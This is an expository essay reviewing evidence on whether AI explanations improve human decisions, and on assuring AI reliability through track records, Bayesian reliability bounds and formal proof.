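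Guo and colleagues prove that the ideal reasoner never gains from an explanation. A program computes the explanation from the case and the system's output, so anyone who already has both, and can draw every inference from them, learns nothing new. This is less damaging than it sounds. The sum of a column of figures contains nothing that isn't in the column, and people still use calculators. But it does mean that an explanation can help only by making up for something its reader fails to extract from the case. (The proof assumes that the reader sees everything the system saw. A loan officer who gets a summary of the application may learn a new fact from the explanation.)

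They then define X as the information in the case, Z as the explanation, and H as the decisions people make without the explanation.

- The theoretic value, R(X) − R(∅), is the most that anyone could gain by treating cases individually. It depends on the decision and not on the explanation.
- The complementary value, R(X) − R(H), is the part of this that people's own decisions don't already capture. The explanation's direct contribution to it is R(H, Z) − R(H).
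- The behavioural value is the change in payoff when real people get the explanation, which a randomized experiment can measure.

For the biopsy decision, with hospital records and chest X-rays as the information, the theoretic value was about 0.12 per patient, roughly a quarter of the baseline. LIME, SHAP and two kinds of example directly supplied little of this possible improvement. Guo and colleagues derived the doctors' decisions by applying a rule to radiology reports, so the calculation is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measurement of doctors.

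The complementary value is the most useful of the three for planning, because a researcher can estimate it before paying for a trial, by watching people work without explanations. If these people already use nearly all the information in a case, no explanation will improve their decisions much.

### Random highlights and empty explanations

Guo and colleagues tried the method on two published experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with an AI's prediction to help them. Adding a LIME heatmap of important words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), and adding similar reviews as examples raised it by 8 (4 to 11). Adding a heatmap that highlighted random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10).

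A random heatmap contains no information about the review or the AI. It probably helped because it made people follow the AI more often, and the AI was much better at the task than they were. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports that unaided people in the hotel study scored 51.1%, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people defer to it will raise their accuracy, and people in the study would have scored higher still by copying its answers. The real heatmap's advantage over the random one was only three points, and the intervals overlap.

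So if an experiment compares an explanation only with no explanation, even a large gain doesn't show that the explanation's content contributed to it.

Psychologists had found a similar effect between people, who are more likely to grant a request if it comes with a justification, even one that conveys nothing. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect in software. They split 30 people using a prototype food recommender into three groups, which got no explanations, empty ones or real ones. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. The result is tentative because the sample was small, and the study measured people's trust in the system, not their decisions. The random heatmaps suggest that decisions can shift in the same way.

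In the other experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, by Bansal's team, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. None of four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by more than two points. The low complementary value of the explanations accounts for this, because people can already tell whether a review is favourable, and the explanations contained almost no relevant information that people had not already used in their decisions.

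### People and machines of equal skill

Bansal's team looked at eight earlier results in which explanations improved people's decisions, and in every one the AI would have done better alone. For their own experiment, they therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so that people would gain little by copying it and could do better only by catching its mistakes. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: the two kinds of review and a set of logic questions from a law school admission test.

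On the beer reviews, unaided people scored 82% and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, better than either alone. People who also saw the words LIME picked out scored 88%. The team also tried highlighting evidence for both answers, highlighting both only when the AI was unsure, and using explanations written by a person. None of these significantly beat showing the confidence score alone in any of the tasks.

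Two opposing effects cancelled out in the averages. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they became more willing to agree with it. This resembles automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking carefully oneself. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people found its mistakes there easy to see.

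LIME's highlights may not have been faithful to the model, and people might do better with a true account of it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this with the kind of model that Rudin recommends, one that people can read directly. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's coefficients, and others saw only its output. The model used either two features or all eight, but every participant saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices.

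People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict, but they weren't significantly more inclined to follow it on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped them. The last two apartments in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected these prices less than people who couldn't.

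Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the strange floor plan. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, and those who then saw the coefficients corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants got a note that the apartment was unusual, and the harm from showing the coefficients essentially disappeared. The note gave no information about how the model worked, but it was more useful for catching this kind of mistake than a perfectly faithful explanation.

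Guo and colleagues also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which pooled 370 results on people making decisions with AI. About half of those results involved explanations, and providing one did not significantly improve decisions on average. Because that average covers every kind of task, explanations could still help a good deal on some tasks and do harm on others.

### Factory workers and radiologists

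The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from people doing something close to their own jobs. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, ran two randomized experiments. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect. All of them saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI score from 0 to 100, and one group also got a heatmap showing where the AI suspected a defect. In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which contained one, again with or without heatmaps.

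The table gives the averages. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of bad items that people identify and the share of good items that they pass.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
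| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers with heatmaps followed the AI more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong. Persuasion alone could explain why they followed it more often, but could hardly explain why they overruled more of its errors. Their balanced accuracy was slightly higher than the AI's 95.6%, and they spent no longer on each image than the workers without heatmaps.

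The radiologists' gain of 4.7 points came instead from fewer false alarms. Judging by the averages, these fell from about 14 to about 10 in 43 X-rays of healthy patients, while the share of lesions found was the same with heatmaps as without. With heatmaps, the radiologists agreed with the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. Senoner and colleagues had no comparison group that saw meaningless heatmaps, so the gain may have come from what the heatmaps showed or merely from the radiologists being more willing to agree.

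The overruling rates in both experiments call for caution. The AI's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong about only five images in each experiment, so the rates depend heavily on what those images looked like.

The weight given to each kind of error also matters. The AI alone was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays, or 90%. The radiologists with heatmaps were right on roughly 79%, so they would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI. But the AI missed two of the seven lesions, while the radiologists missed fewer than one on average. Whether a hospital would want the radiologists to defer more depends on how many false alarms it would accept to find one more lesion.

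### Answers that are cheap to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a reason why some explanations help and most don't. It argues that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. It compares this to checking the solution to a hard puzzle in computer science, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no connected points match. Finding a solution can take an enormous search, but anyone can check one quickly.

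In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked 731 people across five studies which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. The researchers measured overreliance, meaning how often participants accepted a wrong suggestion.

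The highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in large ones, which had 50 squares on each side. Solving a large maze takes much more effort than following a coloured line and looking for a wall. When the AI gave its route in words ("left, up, right"), people overrelied on it about as often as when they got no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

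Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain, and an explanation helps if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. The mazes were very favourable to explanations, though, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. In the terms of the worked example, w could reach 100% while r stayed at zero. With an 80% adviser and a person who is right 70% of the time, accuracy would then be 94%.

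Most explanations in use are not like this. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that labels a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The reviewer does praise the effects but goes on to call the film terrible, so a reader who checks only the highlights will agree with a wrong answer. By contrast, if an AI answers "Ulm" when someone asks where Einstein was born, and highlights the sentence in an encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the highlighted sentence settles the question.

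Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people working with the AI beat both the AI alone and people alone. In 21 of the other 24, they showed no such gain, and in the remaining three, people did just as well without the explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they sorted them, and it is easier to call an explanation verifiable after it has worked.

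Senoner's team published their results a year after Fok and Weld's paper, so they are a fairer test of its account. The factory results fit well. A worker can compare the highlighted spot with the picture of the faultless board and see that a component is missing. People recruited online, with no experience of circuit boards, gained almost as much from the heatmaps as the workers did (6.3 points against 7.7), as one would expect if the heatmap turned the task into a quick visual comparison. The radiologists' results fit less neatly. A heatmap shows them where to look, but the hard part of the job is deciding whether a faint shadow is a lesion, and they still have to search the whole image to clear a patient. Fok and Weld's account correctly predicts that the heatmaps would help less here, but it doesn't obviously predict that radiologists would accept more wrong outputs.

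The apartment prices fit too. Knowing a model's coefficients doesn't help anyone to check what an apartment is worth.

An explanation can pass this test without being faithful. A route highlighted in a maze shows that an exit is reachable even if the AI found the exit another way. Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. They accept, though, that a faithful explanation may teach people more about the system over time and help engineers debug it.

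Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can help without letting the reader verify the answer, because it may merely be correlated with the truth. The worked example supports them. If odd-looking heatmaps are ten times as common among the adviser's mistakes, acting on them raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, even though an odd heatmap doesn't prove that the adviser is wrong. In practice, explanations with so strong a correlation are hard to find. The warning sign that Chapagai and colleagues took from saliency maps did worse than the classifier's own confidence.

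A loan officer can't verify that an applicant would default, but she can verify some of what the network relied on. If the explanation is "income too low" and the form lists £2,400 a year, she can look at the payslips and find that someone left off a zero. An explanation that directs her to a fact she can check may therefore be valuable even when nobody can check the whole decision.

Uncertain outcomes also complicate the idea of appropriate reliance, which usually means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications on which the AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, an officer who followed the advice both times relied on it appropriately only once, although she had no way to tell the cases apart. Fok and Weld would call her reliance appropriate if she follows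 the AI whenever she should expect it to do better than she would. In the first version of the worked example, the adviser is right in only 40 of the 140 cases with odd explanations, so by this definition it is appropriate to overrule it in all 140, including the 40 where it is right.

### Whether end users should get explanations at all

Hatherley and colleagues use some of this evidence to defend post-hoc explanations in medicine. They cite the 4.7-point gain among radiologists as proof that such explanations can improve clinical decisions under some conditions, and the gain supports that modest claim. They also argue that explanations help clinicians tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, quoting the study's general statement that experts with heatmaps were more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. That was true of the factory workers, but the radiologists, who are the clinicians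 in the study, overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes with heatmaps than without them.

Hatherley and colleagues also argue that there is no reason to hold software to a higher standard than human experts. Experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached their judgement, and their explanations can be biased and encourage overconfidence, yet hospitals depend on them. Bansal's experiment gives this argument some support, since explanations written by a person were no better than LIME's. But the human explanations also added nothing to a confidence score. A hospital deciding whether to buy heatmaps needs to know what they would add to its doctors' decisions, and it can't learn that from the faults of human explanations.

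*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with more than forty authors (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), argues by contrast that the field should stop offering post-hoc explanations to end users, including doctors and other experts as well as the public. It would keep the same tools for engineers, who use them to debug models. For everyone else, it proposes that qualified experts test and certify a system's outputs, much as doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades on the strength of clinical trials without fully understanding how it works.

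Afroogh and colleagues argue that faithful explanations overwhelm their readers, while readable ones leave out or distort what the network does. They add that explanations tend to make people rely more on a system's outputs, whether right or wrong, and serve children and people with little digital experience especially badly. They also note that a saliency map doesn't help a radiologist who has already seen a breast lesion and is deciding whether to order a biopsy, because it only highlights the lesion.

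Much of this agrees with the experiments, but one of the reported figures is weaker evidence about explanations than it seems. In a study of 457 clinicians, a biased AI with explanations reportedly lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. Bad advice would presumably have lowered accuracy without any explanation, so isolating the effect of the explanations requires comparing these clinicians with others who got the same bad advice unexplained.

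The dilemma is also wrong to assume that an explanation must describe the network to be useful. The factory heatmaps described almost nothing about how the network worked, but they were useful because they showed workers where to look. Certification could not have replaced them, because even if a certificate established that the AI finds 93% of defective boards, it wouldn't help a worker spot one the AI had missed.

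The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Hatherley and colleagues defend explanations only as one aid among several and also want clinicians to know how reliable a system is. In experiments, attributions that merely list what influenced an output have seldom improved on a confidence score, which supports Afroogh's position. The experiments support Hatherley's position when an explanation points to something the reader can check quickly.

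A bank could find out which kind it has by running a trial on old loans whose outcomes it knows. One group of officers would see only the network's score and confidence, a second would also see the real explanations, and a third would also see explanations taken at random from other applications. If the second group did better than the first but no better than the third, the explanations would only be persuading officers to follow the network. However, the trial could not include refused applications, which are what the explanations are mostly for.

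## Trusting a system by its track record

The bank could drop explanations and tell its loan officers only how often the network has been right. People rely on many things this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that patients got better justified these prescriptions.

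Medicine also shows the danger of preferring a good explanation to a good test. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers had some reason to expect each one to work. If expert theories fail this often, it would be odd to reject an accurate diagnostic network just because no theory explains how it works.

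Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, take a similar view of AI in hospitals. They think current methods can't explain decisions about individual patients well enough, and they warn against requiring explainability. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to achieve the same goals. Internal validation tests a model on held-out cases from the same source as its training data, and external validation tests it on cases from elsewhere.

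The comparison with drugs is a good reply to anyone who demands an explanation for everything, but it is a weaker reason to trust a network with a high accuracy score. Drug trials compare patients who received the drug with patients who didn't, while an accuracy score measures only how well the network's outputs match the correct answers. Doctors may still use an accurate network badly, so the equivalent of a drug trial would compare patients treated with and without the network's help. An aspirin tablet also has the same composition in every hospital, whereas a network's inputs change with the scanner and the staff who operate it.

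### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't say how the process works. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, applies this to algorithms under the name computational reliabilism. On this view, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it comes from a reliable algorithm, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time. *Grounds for trust* (2019) develops the view for computer simulations and treats opacity as a lack of access to the justification for a result. If people can find a justification outside the computation, opacity need not stop them from knowing that the result is right.

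Durán defines reliability as a tendency to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet, so it is more than a track record. People infer this tendency from "reliability indicators", which include the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice around it and its acceptance by a competent community. Biologists trust a microscope partly because its makers used the laws of optics, and partly because other researchers know enough to reject a bad observation.

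One of Durán's examples shows why a test score isn't enough. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on over 1,850 identity photos to tell criminals from other people by their faces. About 1,120 of the photos showed people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had probably found some real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing that someone is a criminal because of their facial traits, however accurate the network is.

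That seems right, but it makes reliabilism more demanding than "trust what works". Background knowledge counts against this classifier, since nobody has a credible account of why faces would reveal criminality. A reliabilist therefore needs reasons to think that a good score will carry over to new cases, and some of those reasons concern what the system responds to.

### Which cases the record covers

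The face classifier's score was measured on a particular collection of photos, in which about two in five people were criminals. Suppose, for illustration, that a version of it catches 90% of criminals and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. In the collection, 86% of the people it flags would be criminals. In a crowd where one person in a hundred is a criminal, only 8% would be, even though the classifier is just as good at telling the two groups apart.

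Error rates can also change with conditions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that when people talk about a program's reliability, they loosely mean its reliability in a particular environment. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Santa Clara University's *Beyond explainability* gives the example of a commercial model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A 2021 investigation found that the model performed worse than its maker, Epic, had claimed. It also relied on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, which would make it least useful for patients whose sepsis they had not yet suspected.

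External validation catches some of these problems, but it misses a misleading cue that is also present at the new hospital. HealthExec's *Mute AI not to be trusted to help make imaging-based diagnoses* quotes a warning about this from the researchers who studied the X-ray markers.

If testers know how conditions in use will differ from those in the test, they can correct for the difference. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes sorting test cases into classes and weighting each class by how often it will occur in use. Suppose a driving system fails on 0.1% of trips in clear weather and 2% of trips in fog. If 5% of the test trips were foggy, its overall failure rate in the test is about 0.2%. In a city where 30% of trips are foggy, the rate would be 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 2% = 0.67%, more than three times as high. The correction works only for differences that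 somebody thought to classify, and weighting can't supply a failure rate for a class that the test left out.

A good track record can hide failures on rare cases, even when conditions stay the same. A cancer detector that is right on 97% of 10,000 scans may have missed all twenty cases of an unusual tumour. If a driving system always fails in a situation that arises once in 10,000 trips, there is a 37% chance that a test of 10,000 random trips won't include that situation.

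### Where testing runs out

The number of tests needed depends on how rare the failures must be. Suppose a system may fail in at most a fraction f₀ of cases, and its true failure rate is about half of that. To show with 95% confidence that it meets the requirement, the margin of error can be at most f₀/2. Using the approximation in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, the number of randomly chosen test cases is

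N = 1.96² × (f₀/2) / (f₀/2)² ≈ 7.7 / f₀

A bank that will accept one default in every twenty loans needs about 154 loans to check whether defaults stay within that limit. Checking a limit of one failure in 10,000 requires about 77,000 cases, and checking a limit of one in a billion requires 7.7 billion.

Aviation has requirements of the last kind. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the combined operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which implies no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

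A clean test provides surprisingly little evidence of such a rate. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for n hours without failing. They assume that it fails at a constant but unknown rate λ, so its chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). If the observer began by treating all rates as equally plausible, the chance of surviving m more hours is

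∫ e^(−λ(n+m)) dλ / ∫ e^(−λn) dλ = n / (n + m)

where both integrals run over all rates from zero upwards. For m = n this is one half, so another n hours without failure is an even bet. For m = 10n it is 1/11, or about 9%. To get even odds of a billion clean hours, engineers would need to have seen a billion already, which would take one system about 115,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby note that with a thousand copies running at once it would still take over a century.

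Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They calculated that if a system may fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, testers running ten copies at once would wait, on average, about 114,000 years to see a single failure.

Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating from the improvement doesn't help much either. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data on six programs and estimated that testers would need 45,000 to 680,000 years to find the last fault before each program became reliable enough. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

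Simulation can greatly speed up testing. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles and simulated more than 10 billion by 2020. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that when tests become easier to run, other doubts become more important, such as whether the simulated conditions and the program that marks the results can be trusted.

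### Conservative Bayesian inference

Regulators certify aircraft, and the safety record of those aircraft suggests that this is reasonable. Bloomfield and Rushby's explanation is that before a system has any operating experience, engineers already have some confidence that it has no critical fault. Conservative Bayesian inference treats this prior confidence as a probability and combines it with a failure-free operating record, while assuming as little as possible about everything else.

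Let p be the prior confidence. With probability p, the system never fails critically. With probability 1 − p it has a fault that causes failures at some rate q per hour. The chance that it survives n + m hours, divided by the chance that it survives the first n, gives the chance of m more clean hours after n clean ones:

[p + (1 − p)e^(−q(n+m))] / [p + (1 − p)e^(−qn)]

Nobody knows q, so the assessor uses whichever value makes this fraction smallest. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, proved that the result is a true worst case. The assessor may believe in any mixture of failure rates, and the chance of survival will still be at least this high. (They counted demands on a system instead of hours, but the reasoning is the same.)

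The worst rate is neither very high nor very low. A fault with a very high rate would almost certainly have shown up in the test, and one with a very low rate will probably do no harm later. The worst fault is rare enough to have escaped the test and common enough to cause trouble afterwards. For p = 0.95 and m = 10n, it causes about one failure in every 4.1n hours. A system with this fault has a 78% chance of passing the test and only a 6.9% chance of surviving the test and the following 10n hours. The bound is therefore

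(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.069) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.784) ≈ 96%

The next table gives the guaranteed chance of survival for other values.

| Prior confidence p | Another n hours | Another 10n hours | Another 100n hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 48.1% | 15.7% | 10.7% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 59.6% | 51.6% |
| 0.9 | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90.5% |
| 0.95 | 98.7% | 96.4% | 95.3% |

As the forecast extends further ahead, the bound falls towards p but never below it. For an assessor with p = 0.95, the clean test adds only 1.4 percentage points to the forecast for the next 10n hours, so she had most of her confidence before the test began.

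With p = 0, the clean test guarantees nothing. An assessor who is sure that there is a fault, and who assumes nothing about its failure rate, can't rule out that the system passed by luck, even if a high failure rate would have made passing very unlikely. The even bet relied on the extra assumption that all rates were equally plausible at the start. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that priors meant to express ignorance can look cautious and still make confidence grow too quickly.

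Even with p = 0.95, showing that an aircraft type will survive a billion hours would take about 100 million hours of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an alternative they call bootstrapping. At first, only a few aircraft are flying, and the engineers need confidence only in the next few months. If 10,000 hours without failure justify the next 100,000, and those also pass without failure, the total of 110,000 justifies the next 1.1 million. Five such steps bring the total to about 1.6 billion hours. The early passengers are in effect part of the test, but there are few of them while there is little evidence.

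A system can have a high chance of survival and still be unacceptable. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine software that has a 90% chance of being free of catastrophic faults but, if it has one, fails on 1% of flights. Few people would accept that, so the two researchers think regulators would also want evidence that the failure rate is low even if a fault exists. A single critical failure also invalidates the argument, because it proves that there was a fault and so reduces p, the probability that there is none, to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, since engineers would normally ground such a system and look for the cause.

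### What could justify prior confidence in a trained network

Two systems with identical failure-free records can deserve very different amounts of trust. After n hours without failure, a system's chance of running another 10n hours without failure is at least 96% if the probability that it had no faults was judged to be 0.95 beforehand, and at least 60% if that probability was 0.5. Knowing how a system works can justify a higher starting probability. Bloomfield and Rushby accordingly base confidence in traditional systems on "near-complete understanding" of how they work, what their hazards are and how the design deals with them.

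An explanation of a network can help only in the same way. In the earlier invented example, the chance of a serious fault fell from 10% to 4.7% when the explanation method raised no flag. That raises p from 90% to 95.3%, and the bound for another 10n hours from 92.7% to 96.6%. A method that flags faulty and sound models equally often leaves p at 90%, however convincing its explanations are.

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two other sources of prior confidence, one of which is a developer's record with similar products. If n earlier products all succeeded and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2), so it takes 18 successes in a row to reach 95%. Somebody also has to judge whether the new product is similar enough to the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. Judging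 similarity is probably harder for networks, because a change in the training data can change their behaviour in unplanned ways.

The other source is a verification method that experience has shown to catch most faults. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that, even for conventional software, nobody was collecting data on how often a supposedly proved property turned out to be false. For trained networks, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) notes that small changes to an input can change the output chaotically, and that typically no formal theory guarantees the behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, doubt that engineers can always find reasons for confidence after a system is built. They say this may be infeasible for machine learning, which lacks the structure and design that would supply those reasons.

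A more basic difficulty is that most trained networks make mistakes, so the probability that one has no critical fault may be close to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo allow a weaker claim, that the system is nearly fault-free. If an assessor is 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than some small r, the earlier bound is multiplied by e^(−rm). After 10,000 clean hours, with r at one failure in 10 million hours, the chance of another 100,000 clean hours is still at least about 95%. With r at one in 100,000 hours, the bound drops to 35%. The method therefore helps only if engineers can justify confidence in a failure rate far lower than most networks have shown.

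The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that the outcome of one test doesn't affect the chance of failure in the next. If the tests are all run under similar conditions, a thousand successes may be little better evidence than one. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, report that small departures from independence can make a significant difference. They also stress that these methods are conservative only relative to a particular claim and statistical model. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when tests may be correlated and the prior evidence is weak, a cautious assessor's confidence can eventually fall as failure-free runs accumulate.

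A change of conditions weakens the record further. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves to an area with fewer adverse situations. The assessor starts 80% confident that the car is safe and 90% confident that the new area is no worse than the old one. After 200 clean scenarios in the new area, her confidence in the car's safety is at least 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old area raises this to about 89.9%, and more of them would add little. Retraining the network raises the same problem, because the record then belongs to an earlier version.

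Engineers can avoid some of these problems by seeking prior confidence in something simpler than the network. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a design for self-driving cars with a "doer", a "checker" and a fallback. The network can propose an action, but the car carries it out only if the checker approves. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues intended their version of the method, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, for systems simple enough to be "possibly perfect", and a checker might be one. For example, it could confirm that the planned path keeps a minimum distance from every detected object, but it would not protect a pedestrian whom the sensors had missed.

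## Proof, and reasoned arguments that fall short of it

If the checker in a self-driving car is simple enough, engineers can prove mathematically that it never approves a path within two metres of a detected object. The proof covers every possible path, including those that no test driver will try, but it doesn't show that two metres is enough on an icy road.

### What a proof leaves open

Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who wrote that the most anyone can prove is that a program satisfies a formal specification, and that whether the specification does anything useful is "not susceptible to mathematical argument". In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer pointed to another limit. A proof is about a program as an abstract object, but a car depends on a physical computer, which can overheat or lose power.

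It is also easy to write down the wrong property. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Fermat's Last Theorem is about whole numbers and powers of three or more, and someone might write it as

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody will be able to prove it. Accidentally writing a statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous. Suppose a bank wants to prove that raising the income figure alone never turns an approval into a refusal, but its engineers accidentally write the rule only for applicants without debts. The proof may well succeed, and the network may still refuse an indebted applicant for earning more.

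Readers can also assume that a proof covers more than it does. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the results came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, according to Xena, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a proof because their colleagues read it, use it and find its mistakes. They thought nobody would do this for long, tedious proofs about programs. Computers now check such proofs, which answers part of the objection. But the checking software can have faults too, and Lean has had a bug that affected its soundness. Somebody also still has to read the statement being proved and decide whether it is the right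 one.

### Explanations that come with a guarantee

A proof can also back up an explanation of a single output. An abductive explanation is a set of input features that fixes the output whatever values the other features take, and from which nobody can remove a feature without losing that guarantee. In symbols, let x be the input, f the classifier and Ω(x) the set of altered inputs under consideration. A set of features S is sufficient if

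for every x′ in Ω(x): if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then f(x′) = f(x)

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, describe a small classifier for university admissions. It uses four yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has work experience, is applying for the first time, passed the entrance exam and has good grades. Suppose an applicant has all four and gets in. Work experience and good grades together are enough to guarantee admission, though neither is enough alone. The other two features can combine in four ways, and in each case the classifier gives an applicant with work experience and good grades a score above 0.9, when 0.5 is enough for admission.

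The same table of scores yields two other explanations for this applicant. Being a first-time applicant with a passed exam and good grades is also enough for admission, and so is being a first-time applicant with a passed exam and work experience. All three sets of features are minimal, because removing any feature breaks the guarantee, but the earlier one is the smallest. An admissions officer who saw only that one might wrongly conclude that nobody gets in without good grades.

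These explanations can distinguish the two machines that the Shapley formula scored identically. When both parts are faulty, the explanation for the machine that fails only if both are faulty has to include both faults. For the machine that fails if either part is faulty, each fault is a complete explanation by itself, so a mechanic can see that repairing only one part won't be enough.

A bank might explain that an applicant's income and debts are enough for it to refuse her, whatever the rest of her form contains. She then knows that another year in her job won't help by itself, but not how much more she would have to earn or whether the refusal was a good decision.

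The guarantee takes a lot of computation. A program typically starts with all the features fixed and releases them one at a time, checking each time whether any values of the released features could change the output. If they could, it fixes the last feature again. The number of checks grows in proportion to the number of features, and *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that each check on a neural network is NP-complete. That means every known exact method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. The program can't save time by testing each feature separately and releasing all that pass. In the machine that fails if either part is faulty, each fault passes this test because the other one keeps the machine broken, but releasing both would allow the machine to work.

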